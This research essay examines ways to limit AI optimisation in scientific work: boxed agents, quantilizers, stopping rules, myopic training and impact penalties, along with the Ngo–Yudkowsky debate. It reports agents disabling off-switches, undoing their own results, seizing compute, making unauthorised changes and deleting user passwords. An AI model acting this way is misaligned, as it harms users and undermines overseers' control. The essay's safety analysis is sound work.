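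In this arrangement, the Riemann story fails at an early step. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, after he leaves the room. By then it has already received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Gaining a thousand data centres afterwards would not increase that reward, so even an all-knowing BoMAI would have no incentive to acquire them.

That argument requires the room to let no information out and the computer to be free from tampering. It also requires BoMAI to have the right beliefs about where its reward comes from, which was harder to ensure. BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory, and that tricking an operator today could lead someone to change that number next week. If nobody has ever altered the memory, BoMAI's experience is equally consistent with this belief and the correct one.

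Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by penalising theories that need a lot of memory to calculate what happens during an episode. They assumed that the true theory is among those BoMAI considers, and that any sufficiently accurate theory in which outside events feed back into the current reward needs more memory than the true one. Under these assumptions, they proved that a severe enough penalty makes it very probable that BoMAI will eventually plan only with harmless theories. They could offer only informal arguments about how it would behave before then. No real computer could run the algorithm, because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it.

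The design gives research a stopping point, since the session ends whether or not BoMAI has answered the question. BoMAI can remember earlier sessions, but it has no reason to do work in one session that would help it only in the next. People running a malaria project would therefore have to divide it into pieces, bring test results into the room and judge each proposal during the session.

Their judgement then becomes the weak point. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledged, BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and its reward favours correct answers only as far as the operator can recognise them. They did not consider this dangerous, because people who discovered that a solution was faulty could ask for the best argument against the next one. That seems right for a proof, but people might discover a fault in a drug only after patients had taken it. An AI indifferent to the outside world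 won't try to seize power there, but it also won't take care to avoid harming it.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different way to limit an AI, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Designers give her quantilizer a base distribution, which is the probability that a person would choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability. If q is 1, the AI imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can choose any plan a person might conceivably make.

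Discarding the other plans can make a remaining one at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) gives this as

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

where D(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer does. Multiply both sides by the harm that each action would do and add up over all the actions. The quantilizer's expected harm comes to at most 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic and q is 1%, the risk is at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000.

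The great attraction of the idea is that this holds without anyone having to define a catastrophe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but a hard search for the best-scoring apple might choose only among bad ones.

MIRI gave the example of an AI that is asked to reduce cancer rates and could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A maximiser with a carelessly specified score might choose that plan, but a quantilizer rarely would, because hardly any person would. For the same reason, a quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximiser, provided that doing so is very rare in the base distribution. That condition is harder to meet now that researchers commonly give difficult problems to stronger AIs.

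Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise those points leaned so far that it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. A quantilizer with q at 1% also clearly beat plain imitation of human players at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game for which the theory guaranteed anything.

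### What the guarantee costs a discoverer

The formula that limits harmful plans also limits brilliant ones. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, as before, and one in a billion would produce a breakthrough.

| Fraction q | Chance of picking a breakthrough plan, at most | Chance of picking a catastrophic plan, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
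| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | No limit |
| 1 in a billion | Certain | No limit |

Finding the breakthrough reliably requires a q of about one in a billion. The formula then gives an upper bound of 1,000 on the probability of catastrophe, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. In general, the guarantee is useful for discovery only if catastrophes are rarer than breakthroughs among ordinary plans.

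Disaster can be unlikely even when the guarantee is empty, because the limit describes the worst case, in which the catastrophic plans all rank near the top. If they score no better than other plans, they are no more common in the top fraction than elsewhere. But nobody could safely assume that they score no better, because a plan that seizes a lot of computing power might well score highly on a hard problem.

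The numbers also depend on the field. Almost no text a mathematician might write as an attempted proof would cause a catastrophe. If the rate were one in a thousand trillion, even a q of one in a billion would keep the risk to at most one in a million. Plans for biological experiments are much more likely to be dangerous, so q would have to be much larger to keep the risk that low. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 essay, concludes that the method suits tasks where doing better than a human demonstrator by some small factor is enough. A lot of routine science, such as improving a known drug, fits that description better than the search for a new kind of drug does.

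Splitting the research into stages does not solve the problem. If an AI picks each of nine successive steps from the top 10%, a particular sequence can become a billion times as likely as it was among people. That is enough to reach the breakthrough, but it weakens the limit on harm from the whole sequence by the same factor. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the situations that quantilizers handle badly.

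Someone also has to supply the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy one would come from. Language models trained on human writing are an obvious candidate. An AI could draw 100 plans from such a model and carry out the best one, which makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was in a single draw. But companies train these models further to get results, so the models' plans may no longer resemble those of ordinary people. And finding a one-in-a-billion plan this way would take about a billion draws, and someone would have to score each one.

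### Why research resists stopping rules

The broomstick's 95% rule relied on Mickey knowing that filling a cauldron takes a few buckets, so he could ask for a high chance of success without asking for much effort. Nobody knows how long it will take to settle an open conjecture. In the earlier lottery model of computing power, a 95% chance of success takes about three times C, the number that measures the difficulty of the problem, so the AI needs 300 units if C is 100 and 30,000 if C is 10,000. If the designers fix only the chance of success, they therefore can't state a limit on the effort in advance.

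There may also be no plan that reaches 95%, and the designers then have to decide what the AI should do. If it does nothing, it is useless for hard problems. If it carries out the best plan it can find, it is a maximiser again on the problems where people most want its help.

A budget avoids this difficulty. The limits of $300 and 72 hours in the test on Erdős's conjectures turned "settle this conjecture" into "work on this conjecture for up to 72 hours", a task that ends whether or not the conjecture is settled. Human research has similar limits, since grants expire and funders decide whether to renew them. But the limit is arbitrary. When Epoch AI later allowed larger budgets, one of the new disproofs cost more than $300 even in its cheaper successful run, so the original limit would have cut that run off. As with any spending cap, an AI still pursuing the proof when the money runs out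 has a reason to get the limit raised.

Research questions also produce more questions. A chemist who finds a molecule that kills the malaria parasite will want to know how it works, why a few parasites survive and whether their descendants will too. Some of these questions are distractions, but others must be answered to know whether the drug is useful. A rule that allowed only the original question would block work that turns out to be necessary for answering it, such as proving a theorem on which the main proof depends. But if the AI may pursue whatever seems relevant, the project has no natural end.

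Finally, people may recognise success only later. In 1971, Tu Youyou's team in Beijing was testing traditional remedies against malaria. An extract of sweet wormwood looked promising at first but did poorly when the team repeated the test. After Tu switched to a lower-heat extraction method, the extract cleared the parasites from infected mice and led to one of the most important malaria drugs in use. The team would have lost the discovery under a rule to abandon any plant that failed a repeat test, and would have been left with the wrong extract if it had been told to stop at the first promising result.

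Formal mathematics largely avoids this last problem because a proof checker can immediately verify whether a proof is correct. "Stop when the checker accepts a proof or after 72 hours, whichever comes first" is about as good a stopping rule as a research task can have. In laboratory science, the practical answer is to give the AI one limited attempt at a time and have people decide whether to continue. The project as a whole is still open-ended, but the AI does not have to pursue it beyond its current attempt.

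### Training language models to look less far ahead

Most of these designs assume that engineers can write a decision rule into an AI. Companies train language models instead, and telling one to keep something within bounds doesn't ensure that it will. The BioBlue tests from March 2025 were modelled on biology and economics, where too much of a good thing can be as bad as too little. Language models failed them in systematic ways that resembled runaway optimisers.

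A December 2025 research agenda by Roland Pihlakas, from the same list, proposes training AI on scores with diminishing returns and with targets like those living bodies maintain, such as a steady temperature. The targets matter more than the diminishing returns, because the broomstick kept going even though each bucket added less to its score than the one before.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, considers several ways of limiting how AI agents optimise, including making them pursue their targets less strongly. This could help if finding a loophole in the reward takes more searching than finding the behaviour the designers wanted. But the report argues that it would weaken all of an agent's planning, including the useful parts, and so is unlikely to be worthwhile.

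The report is more favourable to myopic training, which adjusts the system using only outcomes within a short horizon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good result at the end of a long job can reinforce every step that led to it, including an early step that set up a trick. Myopic training gives the system no incentive to prepare tricks that would succeed only beyond that horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in 2025 on language models that wrote software. A model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and the final reward depended on whether the program passed. Ordinary training gives the model a reason to write tests that almost any program would pass. In the myopic version, an overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the reward for writing them depended only on that judgment, not on whether the program later passed. According to *An Approach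 to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, combining short horizons with approval in this way can prevent tricks that take several steps.

In comments on Yudkowsky's 2016 list of problems, Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, suggested that an AI should treat the instruction "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. People would reject steps with huge side effects, so the AI could learn to avoid them without anyone defining a side effect. Christiano took Yudkowsky to expect that this would be hard to learn. The software experiment gives Christiano's view some support, because the overseer's approval replaced a written definition of a good test.

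An overseer can tell a good software test from a weak one fairly easily, but in research the overseer has to judge whether a step is promising before anyone knows where it leads. Experienced chemists can often do this, and their approval may be enough for routine experiments. But some of the most important discoveries began with a step whose value an overseer would not have seen, and a system trained on an overseer's approval has little incentive to take such steps.

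## Can the side effects of a task be limited?

The simplest way to keep the broomstick from flooding the workshop is to forbid flooding, but the broomstick could still empty the village well or lock Mickey out so that he can't tip the cauldron over. Each of those would need its own rule. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI built to cure cancer. After forbidding it to kill the patient, its designers think of plans that would imprison people or make them less happy or less free, and have to forbid those too. A list that is long enough for one AI may be too short for a more capable one, which has more ways of reaching its goal.

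Being thorough doesn't solve this, because the list has to cover everything the task doesn't mention. AI researchers met a version of the problem in the 1960s, when they tried to use logic to describe the effects of a robot moving a block. They had to state both what the action changed and everything it didn't, such as the colour of the walls. They called this the frame problem.

A blanket rule against irreversible change is too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared a robot crossing a room, which should not break the vase in its path, with a robot making an omelette, which has to break eggs. Neither breakage can be undone, so a ban would forbid both. A penalty can be large enough to stop the first robot from breaking the vase to save a few seconds, yet small enough to let the second break eggs for the omelette.

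As Yudkowsky explained in 2016, impact penalties rest on the hope that a big impact is easier to define than a bad one, because what is bad depends on everything people value. An AI that avoided big changes, or checked them with its user, would then avoid the bad ones too.

### Subtracting the impact

Armstrong and Levinstein gave the general form:

U = u − μR

u is how well the AI does its task, R is how much it changes the world, and μ is the weight on that change. The AI picks the plan with the highest U. In the earlier model of computing power, the price on rented machines failed because it did not apply to stolen ones. R is supposed to include every kind of change, so stealing would count too. Armstrong and Levinstein also wanted u to have a maximum that the AI could easily get close to, so that extra success could never outweigh the penalty for unlimited impact.

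Suppose an AI has two plans for settling a conjecture. Plan A uses the computers the AI's owners assigned to it, and has a 60% chance of success and an R of 0.1. Plan B takes over a data centre, and has a 95% chance of success and an R of 5. Doing nothing scores zero.

| Weight μ | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.595 | 0.70 | Takes over the data centre |
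| 0.2 | 0.58 | −0.05 | Uses its assigned computers |
| 10 | −0.4 | −49.05 | Nothing |

Plan B beats plan A when 0.95 − 5μ is greater than 0.6 − 0.1μ, or when μ is below about 0.071. Plan A beats doing nothing when μ is below 6. Plan A is therefore the best option for any weight between about 0.071 and 6, which gives the designers plenty of room for error.

The range of usable weights is much narrower if R is a poor measure. Suppose R mostly leaves out computers and gives the takeover a value of 0.2 instead of 5. The usable range shrinks to between 3.5 and 6, and a designer who tries 10, sees the AI sit idle and then tries 1 skips that range entirely. If R gives the takeover a value of 0.05, which is less than its value for plan A, then plan B scores higher than plan A at every weight, and adjusting μ cannot help.

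Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very large weight μ and lowering it until the AI did something useful. They thought this unsafe because the AI might stay idle through a million small reductions and then become dangerous at the next one, without ever being useful. There might also be no safe weight at which the AI was useful. If people would report and discuss anything the AI achieved, even a modest success could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, so every useful plan would have a large R.

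### What counts as a change

To calculate R, designers need a baseline world to compare with the actual one. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI was never turned on. They made this a real possibility by sending the start signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be useless, because any action disturbs the air and eventually the weather. They imagined an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Serving apricots instead of biscuits might decide who wins, but so might countless other trifles, and nobody could have predicted it. The penalty should therefore compare what was likely in each world, using a long list of rough measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices on the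 Shanghai stock exchange. If v stands for one combination of results, a possible penalty is

R = the largest value, over all v, of |P(v if the AI is on) − P(v if it is off)|

The several billion measurements, including those of Io, don't have to matter in themselves. The proposal assumes that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing at least some of them. But the proposal remained theoretical, and the AI would have to estimate R itself, so its mistakes about the world would also lead it to misjudge its impact.

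Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind proposed measuring lost options instead. Their measure, relative reachability, asks which states of the world the AI could still bring about:

R = (1/N) × the sum over all states s of max(reach(s from the baseline) − reach(s from now), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and reach is 1 for a state the AI can certainly get to and 0 for one it cannot. A refined version assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach. In a toy world with 100 states, if the AI could have reached 90 of them from the baseline but can now reach only 60 of those 90, R is 0.3. Being able to reach new states does not reduce the penalty. Breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one because it rules out more arrangements of the room.

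Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Turner later led the work on the theorems about keeping options open. In their method, attainable utility preservation, designers give the AI a set of extra goals that it never pursues. For each goal i, Q_i(a) is how well the AI could do at it after taking action a, and Q_i(nothing) is how well it could do after staying idle for a moment. The penalty is

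R(a) = sum of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)| ÷ sum of Q_i(nothing)

The extra goals can be random. Wrecking an expensive machine in a factory interferes with many goals, so it probably interferes with whatever the designers wanted but failed to write down. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so gains in ability are penalised as much as losses. Seizing the data centre is therefore penalised, because it would make the AI better at almost everything. Relative reachability, in its usual form, penalises only the loss of abilities.

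### Sushi, vases and an off-switch

The researchers tested these penalties in gridworlds, simulations about as complicated as a small board game. The results depended as much on the baseline as on the measure.

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the AI starts. In one of Krakovna's tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal nearby. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, agents under either of the two newer penalties with this baseline took it off the belt before the customer could eat it. An agent with no penalty usually left it alone. A research AI with the same flaw would have a reason to stop other laboratories from changing anything.

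Comparing outcomes with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but creates another. A second test rewarded the agent for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase is broken in the baseline, so it counts as impact for as long as it stays intact. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behaviour known as offsetting. Offsetting would be worse in medicine, because a patient who would have died without the AI's help would count as impact for as long as she lived, and the AI would have an incentive to undo its treatment.

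Turner and his co-authors instead compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, which they called stepwise inaction. Once the agent has saved the vase, the intact vase becomes part of the next baseline, and the agent pays for saving it only once. They ran several designs through five tests:

| What the agent should do | No penalty | Relative reachability, against never acting | Attainable utility, against the starting state | Attainable utility, against never acting | Attainable utility, stepwise |
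|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid wedging a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Leave its off-switch working | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Save the vase and keep it safe | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Let a pallet reach a person | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

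Only the last design passed every test. As few as five random goals were enough to prevent a side effect, which supports the idea that an action that harms one goal usually harms many. When the weight μ was above 1, the agent never finished, because reaching the goal ended the run, and with it the agent's ability to pursue anything else, which carried a penalty of 1.

Relative reachability also handled the sushi and vase environments correctly when Krakovna and colleagues combined it with a stepwise baseline. Much of the early difference between the two methods came from their baselines. But each of these small test environments contained one side effect that the researchers had put there and knew how to recognise.

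### Harm in small steps

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, which is that it can understate the effect of an action such as disabling the off-switch. Suppose one of the extra goals earns a point for every moment the agent stays on, and each later point counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and waiting a moment before disabling it is worth 249. A comparison with a single idle moment therefore penalizes the agent by only 1 point, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. Turner and colleagues fixed this by having the agent predict what would follow if it acted once and then stayed idle for several steps. A version without this prediction disabled the switch.

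Splitting a harmful project into pieces could exploit the same gap, because each completed piece becomes part of the next baseline. Whether this works depends on how R grows with the size of a change. If R is proportional to size, the total for a hundred small changes is at least as large as R for the single change they add up to. If R is the square of the size, it is 100 for one change of size 10 but totals only 10 for ten changes of size 1. A measure that ignores changes too small to notice is even worse, because enough of them could add up to a change of any size. Comparing with a world in which the AI never acted would catch the accumulated change, but it brings back the incentive to undo good results.

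Several AIs can also split a project. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that a series of AIs could have a large combined effect even if each had a small one. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence of the others, but admitted that this fixed one problem without showing that there were no others.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argued that no existing baseline dealt properly with offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own actions, because people sometimes want it to do so. They borrowed the example of a robot that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase, so the robot should go back and close the door. A stepwise penalty counts the vase against the robot when it opens the door and gives it no credit for closing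 the door afterwards. Rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays finished would discourage it from undoing its work, but would also give it a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If the driver of a car on a motorway does nothing, the car crashes, and a crash is a poor baseline for comparison. An AI partway through a laboratory experiment could be in a similar position if its job included keeping something cool. Its designers would have to write a safe default for that experiment, which requires the kind of specific knowledge that a general penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

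Larger simulations gave mixed results. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced computer-generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Agents trained there did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) added attainable utility preservation with one randomly generated extra goal. On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, their agent earned 11% more reward than an ordinary agent and caused 39% as many side effects. On a second task it still caused about three quarters as many, and on a third it caused 63% as many but earned less reward. When the penalty for side effects was weighted too heavily, the agent stopped moving.

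A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from the start, prevented side effects better than theirs in two of the worlds where little changed without the agent. In the world with random new cells, the agent with that penalty wandered about and usually got no reward. A laboratory is more like that world, because cultures grow and colleagues move things.

### Language models that do more than users asked

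Language-model agents, which use software on a person's behalf, get their limits mostly from training and written instructions rather than from a formula for R. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to these agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their method raises the weight after a bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, but they considered it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. Most of the recent evidence concerns the simpler question of whether agents stay within what the user authorised.

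*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer might also add a comment to an internal ticket about the same problem. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% and had little relation to how often a model completed the task.

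Ambiguous requests account for much of those averages. One example is a request to forward Alice's email when Alice had sent two with the same subject. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but went ahead without asking in 38.8% of them. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Even that lower rate would matter to someone who let an agent handle hundreds of requests a week.

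Programming agents can do more lasting damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a folder containing rubbish, project files and the only copy of a set of passwords. When asked to tidy up, three of four agents deleted the passwords. The researchers gave one of them, Claude Code, matched pairs of tasks with and without a statement of what the user permitted. It overstepped in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. One agent product, which stopped to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the underlying model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products.

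*SNARE* (2026) reported that agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs of harmless programming tasks. The method deliberately devoted more runs to the scenarios that most often led an agent to overstep, so this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

A statement of permissions avoids the need for an endless list of prohibitions, because it forbids whatever it does not mention. It works well for files and emails, where each action is easy to name and leaves a record. But tests like these count actions and don't measure the size of their consequences. An authorised email would pass even if it contained a discovery that changes the world, while one stray comment on a ticket would fail.

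### When the discovery is the large effect

A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second. Nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product, and much of the encryption that protects bank payments, private messages and software updates depends on that difficulty. Suppose an AI for pure mathematics finds a fast method and prints it. The AI has acquired nothing and done nothing outside its task, but anyone who read the method could soon forge the signatures that identify genuine software and decrypt some messages recorded years ago. Replacements that don't depend on factoring exist, but organisations take years to install them.

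Checking the answer gives no protection here, even though easy checking made mathematics look safe. Anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors, but the factoring method is dangerous only if its answers are correct.

A beneficial outcome can change the world more than a harmful one. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them small children. A drug that ended those deaths would change the size of families, the number of schools a country needs and government budgets. By almost any measure of size, this would be a bigger change than taking over a data centre.

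In the two-plan example, suppose that making such a discovery adds an impact of D, whichever plan achieves it. Plan A then scores 0.6 − μ(0.1 + 0.6D) and plan B scores 0.95 − μ(5 + 0.95D). The AI chooses plan A only when μ lies between 1/(D + 14) and 1/(D + 1/6).

| Impact of the discovery, D | At weights below this, the AI takes over the data centre | At weights above this, it does nothing | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
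|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 6 | 84 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00099 | 0.00100 | 1.014 |

With D at 1,000, the designers have to set μ to within about 1.4%, even though they can't know the discovery's impact in advance. The takeover is as harmful as before, but its impact is now small compared with the discovery's, so any weight low enough to permit the discovery barely penalizes the takeover.

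The natural fix is to leave the discovery out of R, and Armstrong and Levinstein worked out a way to do this. If the AI is off, another machine sends a random message in its place. The penalty compares the world in which the AI sent its message with the world in which the other machine happened to send the same one. The message's effects appear in both worlds and cancel out, so D is effectively zero. The penalty still covers the AI's influence through any other route, including a stolen data centre, so a wide range of weights is safe again.

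For anyone who wants an AI that only makes discoveries, this is the most useful idea in the literature on impact penalties. But as they acknowledged, it does nothing to make the message safe, and with the factoring method, all the danger is in the message. An AI looking for a malaria drug might find two molecules that work, one of which would soon breed resistant parasites, and the penalty would not steer it toward the other.

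They also described a stricter version, in which an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks and its users announce a year later whether that stock did better than all the others. A random pick would do so one time in a thousand, so a world in which users announce a success is unusual but not strange, and the AI has to keep everything else close to how it would be in that world. The AI can make a lucky result more likely, but no larger than it would be by chance. This would suit a search through a thousand known molecules for one that kills the malaria parasite. It has the same limitation as quantilizers, because a random choice would essentially never produce a fast factoring method.

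Another of their proposals divides the discovery between two AIs. For example, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, one AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI's goals apply only to worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can give the right answer and still count as low-impact. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is running. People must also know that they want the combined result, because two halves of something dangerous would count as low-impact too.

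### Knowledge that can help or harm

In biology, the same research often has both wanted and unwanted effects. Understanding how a virus enters human cells helps people design vaccines, but some of that understanding might also help someone start an outbreak. The size of the effect depends on who reads the research, what they already know, what equipment they have and whether defenders develop countermeasures first. To calculate R, the AI would have to predict all of this.

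There is little evidence on even one part of that prediction. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biological tasks, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. The models did not significantly increase the share of people who completed the whole series. This is mildly reassuring about novices, whose main difficulty may be the hands-on work. But the models dated from mid-2025, and we can infer little from the result about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from a good idea.

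The expected impact also depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to rare disasters. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a harm of size one billion, it adds 1,000 to the expected impact. If the chance is one in ten million, it adds 100. No experiment could safely tell those two chances apart, yet which one the AI uses could determine whether it publishes a vaccine design.

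### Can a penalty do without values?

Lindner and his co-authors describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for producing faster, with a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one process releases 10 kilograms of poison per tonne of product, and another, equally fast, releases 50 kilograms of oxygen. The AI chooses the poison because it weighs less. Raising the penalty would only make the AI shut down the plant, and lowering it would not make the AI prefer the oxygen. The designers could penalize toxicity instead of mass, but they would then be specifying part of what they value. The penalty on mass would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

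Attainable utility preservation lets designers put values in through the extra goals, but as Lindner and colleagues pointed out, choosing those goals well again requires specifying what people want. Every impact measure involves some choice of this kind. Yudkowsky's car-painting AI, if its measure counted reactions to the cars, could reduce its measured impact by altering people's brains so that they never noticed the pink. People object to this because they value their minds more than an accurate count of reactions.

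A penalty can still work well without a full theory of value when the intended change is small and easy to describe. For an obscure theorem, or a test of a thousand molecules in dishes, almost any large effect is unwanted, so size is a good guide. Size doesn't help distinguish the factoring method from the malaria cure, because both would affect hundreds of millions of people. They differ because the cure's effects would be mostly welcome.

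Using R as an alarm would be more promising than subtracting it. Lindner and his co-authors suggested that a high R could prompt the AI to ask its designers for feedback. An AI that had found a fast factoring method could report the discovery but hold back the details until people had decided who should see them first. That might give cryptographers time to replace the vulnerable systems. The decision would rest on those people's values, and they would only have to judge this one discovery.

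But both the alarm and the penalty work only if the AI can predict the effects of its discovery. The AI has to know about banks, encryption and thieves to see that a theorem about prime numbers threatens banks. A mathematical AI with a model of the world as narrow as Deep Blue's would have no reason to seize a data centre, but it would also print the factoring method without warning of the danger.

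## Does discovery require an AI to pursue goals in the world?

It is unclear whether anyone could build an AI that was excellent at mathematics and ignorant of everything else. If discovery requires the kind of planning that agents do, an AI able to replace scientists could also pursue goals in the world, and limiting it to science would improve safety much less than people hope.

### Effort and insight

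In a discussion of this question with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Ngo described two ways discovery might work. On the effort model, scientists constantly pursue goals as they decide which hypotheses are worth considering, work out how to test them and change course when the tests fail. On the insight model, progress depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern matching that has little to do with the insights' later effects on the world.

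If the insight model is right, an AI could supply insights for purposes that people choose. But if the effort model is right, an AI that took over a scientist's work would have to plan as scientists do.

Yudkowsky replied that the effort model was true and the insight model false. He thought insights look detached only because nobody can see the machinery behind them. Someone who has never opened a watch might think the minute hand and the second hand move for unrelated reasons, though the same battery and timing mechanism drive both. He said flashes of insight come to people who were looking in nonrandom places. A scientist may follow a hunch without planning, but her past successes and failures trained the hunch. He compared this to walking, which adults do without a plan because they learned by falling over as babies.

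Ngo thought the effort model probably fit human scientists better, but he wasn't sure it would fit a machine. Evolution has done very little to adapt people for science, so they may have to do deliberately what a better-adapted mind would do by intuition. Evolution adapted people much more thoroughly for physical activity. A sports coach can tell a player what to practise, but nearly all the work is practice that improves the player's intuitions. An AI trained heavily on science might develop its intuitions in a similar way, with people directing its practice as a coach would.

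The walking example supports Ngo's position as much as Yudkowsky's. A baby learns to walk by trying to stay upright, but an adult can walk without paying much attention to that goal. Training that selects for results can therefore produce a skill that works without considering results. Such a skill is less reliable in situations that training never covered, just as an adult crossing ice has to think about each step. Ngo and Yudkowsky partly disagreed about how much of discovery involves such situations.

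Yudkowsky's example of discovery in very unfamiliar territory was inventing nanotechnology, meaning machines built on the scale of molecules. He said this would require, among other things, discarding generalisations that had guided earlier answers, finding new ways to represent the problem, and working out which questions to ask and how to answer them. The AI would have to do this in fields where simulating a billion practice examples is impractical. Yudkowsky asked why an AI that could do all this would not also notice itself and the humans in the world.

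Deep Blue's model of the world covered only the chessboard, and Yudkowsky asked how an inventing AI's model could have any such limit. An AI could notice people without wanting anything from them, but his question is still a serious problem for any plan that relies on the AI's ignorance.

### Theorems and handaxes

In their first conversation, on 5 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about why one ability should bring others with it. Ngo expected a system trained mainly to make predictions to lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. He thought it could understand the world far better than people do while being much less of an agent. He cited GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which could do various reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

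Yudkowsky answered that many problems on unrelated subjects share a form. The solver searches for an option whose predicted results score highly. Choosing a line of proof, shaping a stone tool and manipulating a rival all fit this description. He argued that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they evolved for making handaxes and dealing with each other. People can design cars even though they have no part of the brain for it, as they do for vision.

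He compared this to training a system to drive only red cars. Its makers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could not make it very good at driving red cars and incapable of driving blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. On this view, training an AI hard on science also makes it able to do other things, whether or not anyone asks for those abilities.

Ngo replied that the human case reflects how evolution built humans. Genes carry too little information to pass on what parents know, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours general ability. Our ancestors also had to spend their days surviving rather than solving mathematics problems. Engineers don't have to reproduce either condition. Ngo concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's ability at science than one equally good at taking over the world,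 a task closer to what humans evolved to do.

Yudkowsky accepted the facts about evolution and, broadly, the conclusion. But he predicted that people who didn't know what the two abilities had in common would overestimate how far they could push the scientific one on its own. Ngo pointed out an opposite bias, that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any mind that sees must also hear.

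Both biases are plausible, and nothing in the conversation shows which is larger. Yudkowsky said he had never had much luck explaining what the shared machinery was, so his argument rests on a prediction that readers can't check step by step. GPT-3 generalised across subjects even more than he had argued AI would, which supports his claim that abilities develop together. But it did not seem to pursue goals much, which is what Ngo's view predicted.

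Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI could have a small amount of agency. Ngo thought a system could have "a little bit of" the ability to reason about how to cause things, depending on its training. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days, which would reason well over that time but forget what it was doing if left running for a month. Yudkowsky thought the underlying facilities were what counted. He said that asking the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not much easier than asking it for a hundred million. He considered a short attention span a sensible precaution but did not trust it to stay short. As he recalled, engineers had trained one language model on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000.

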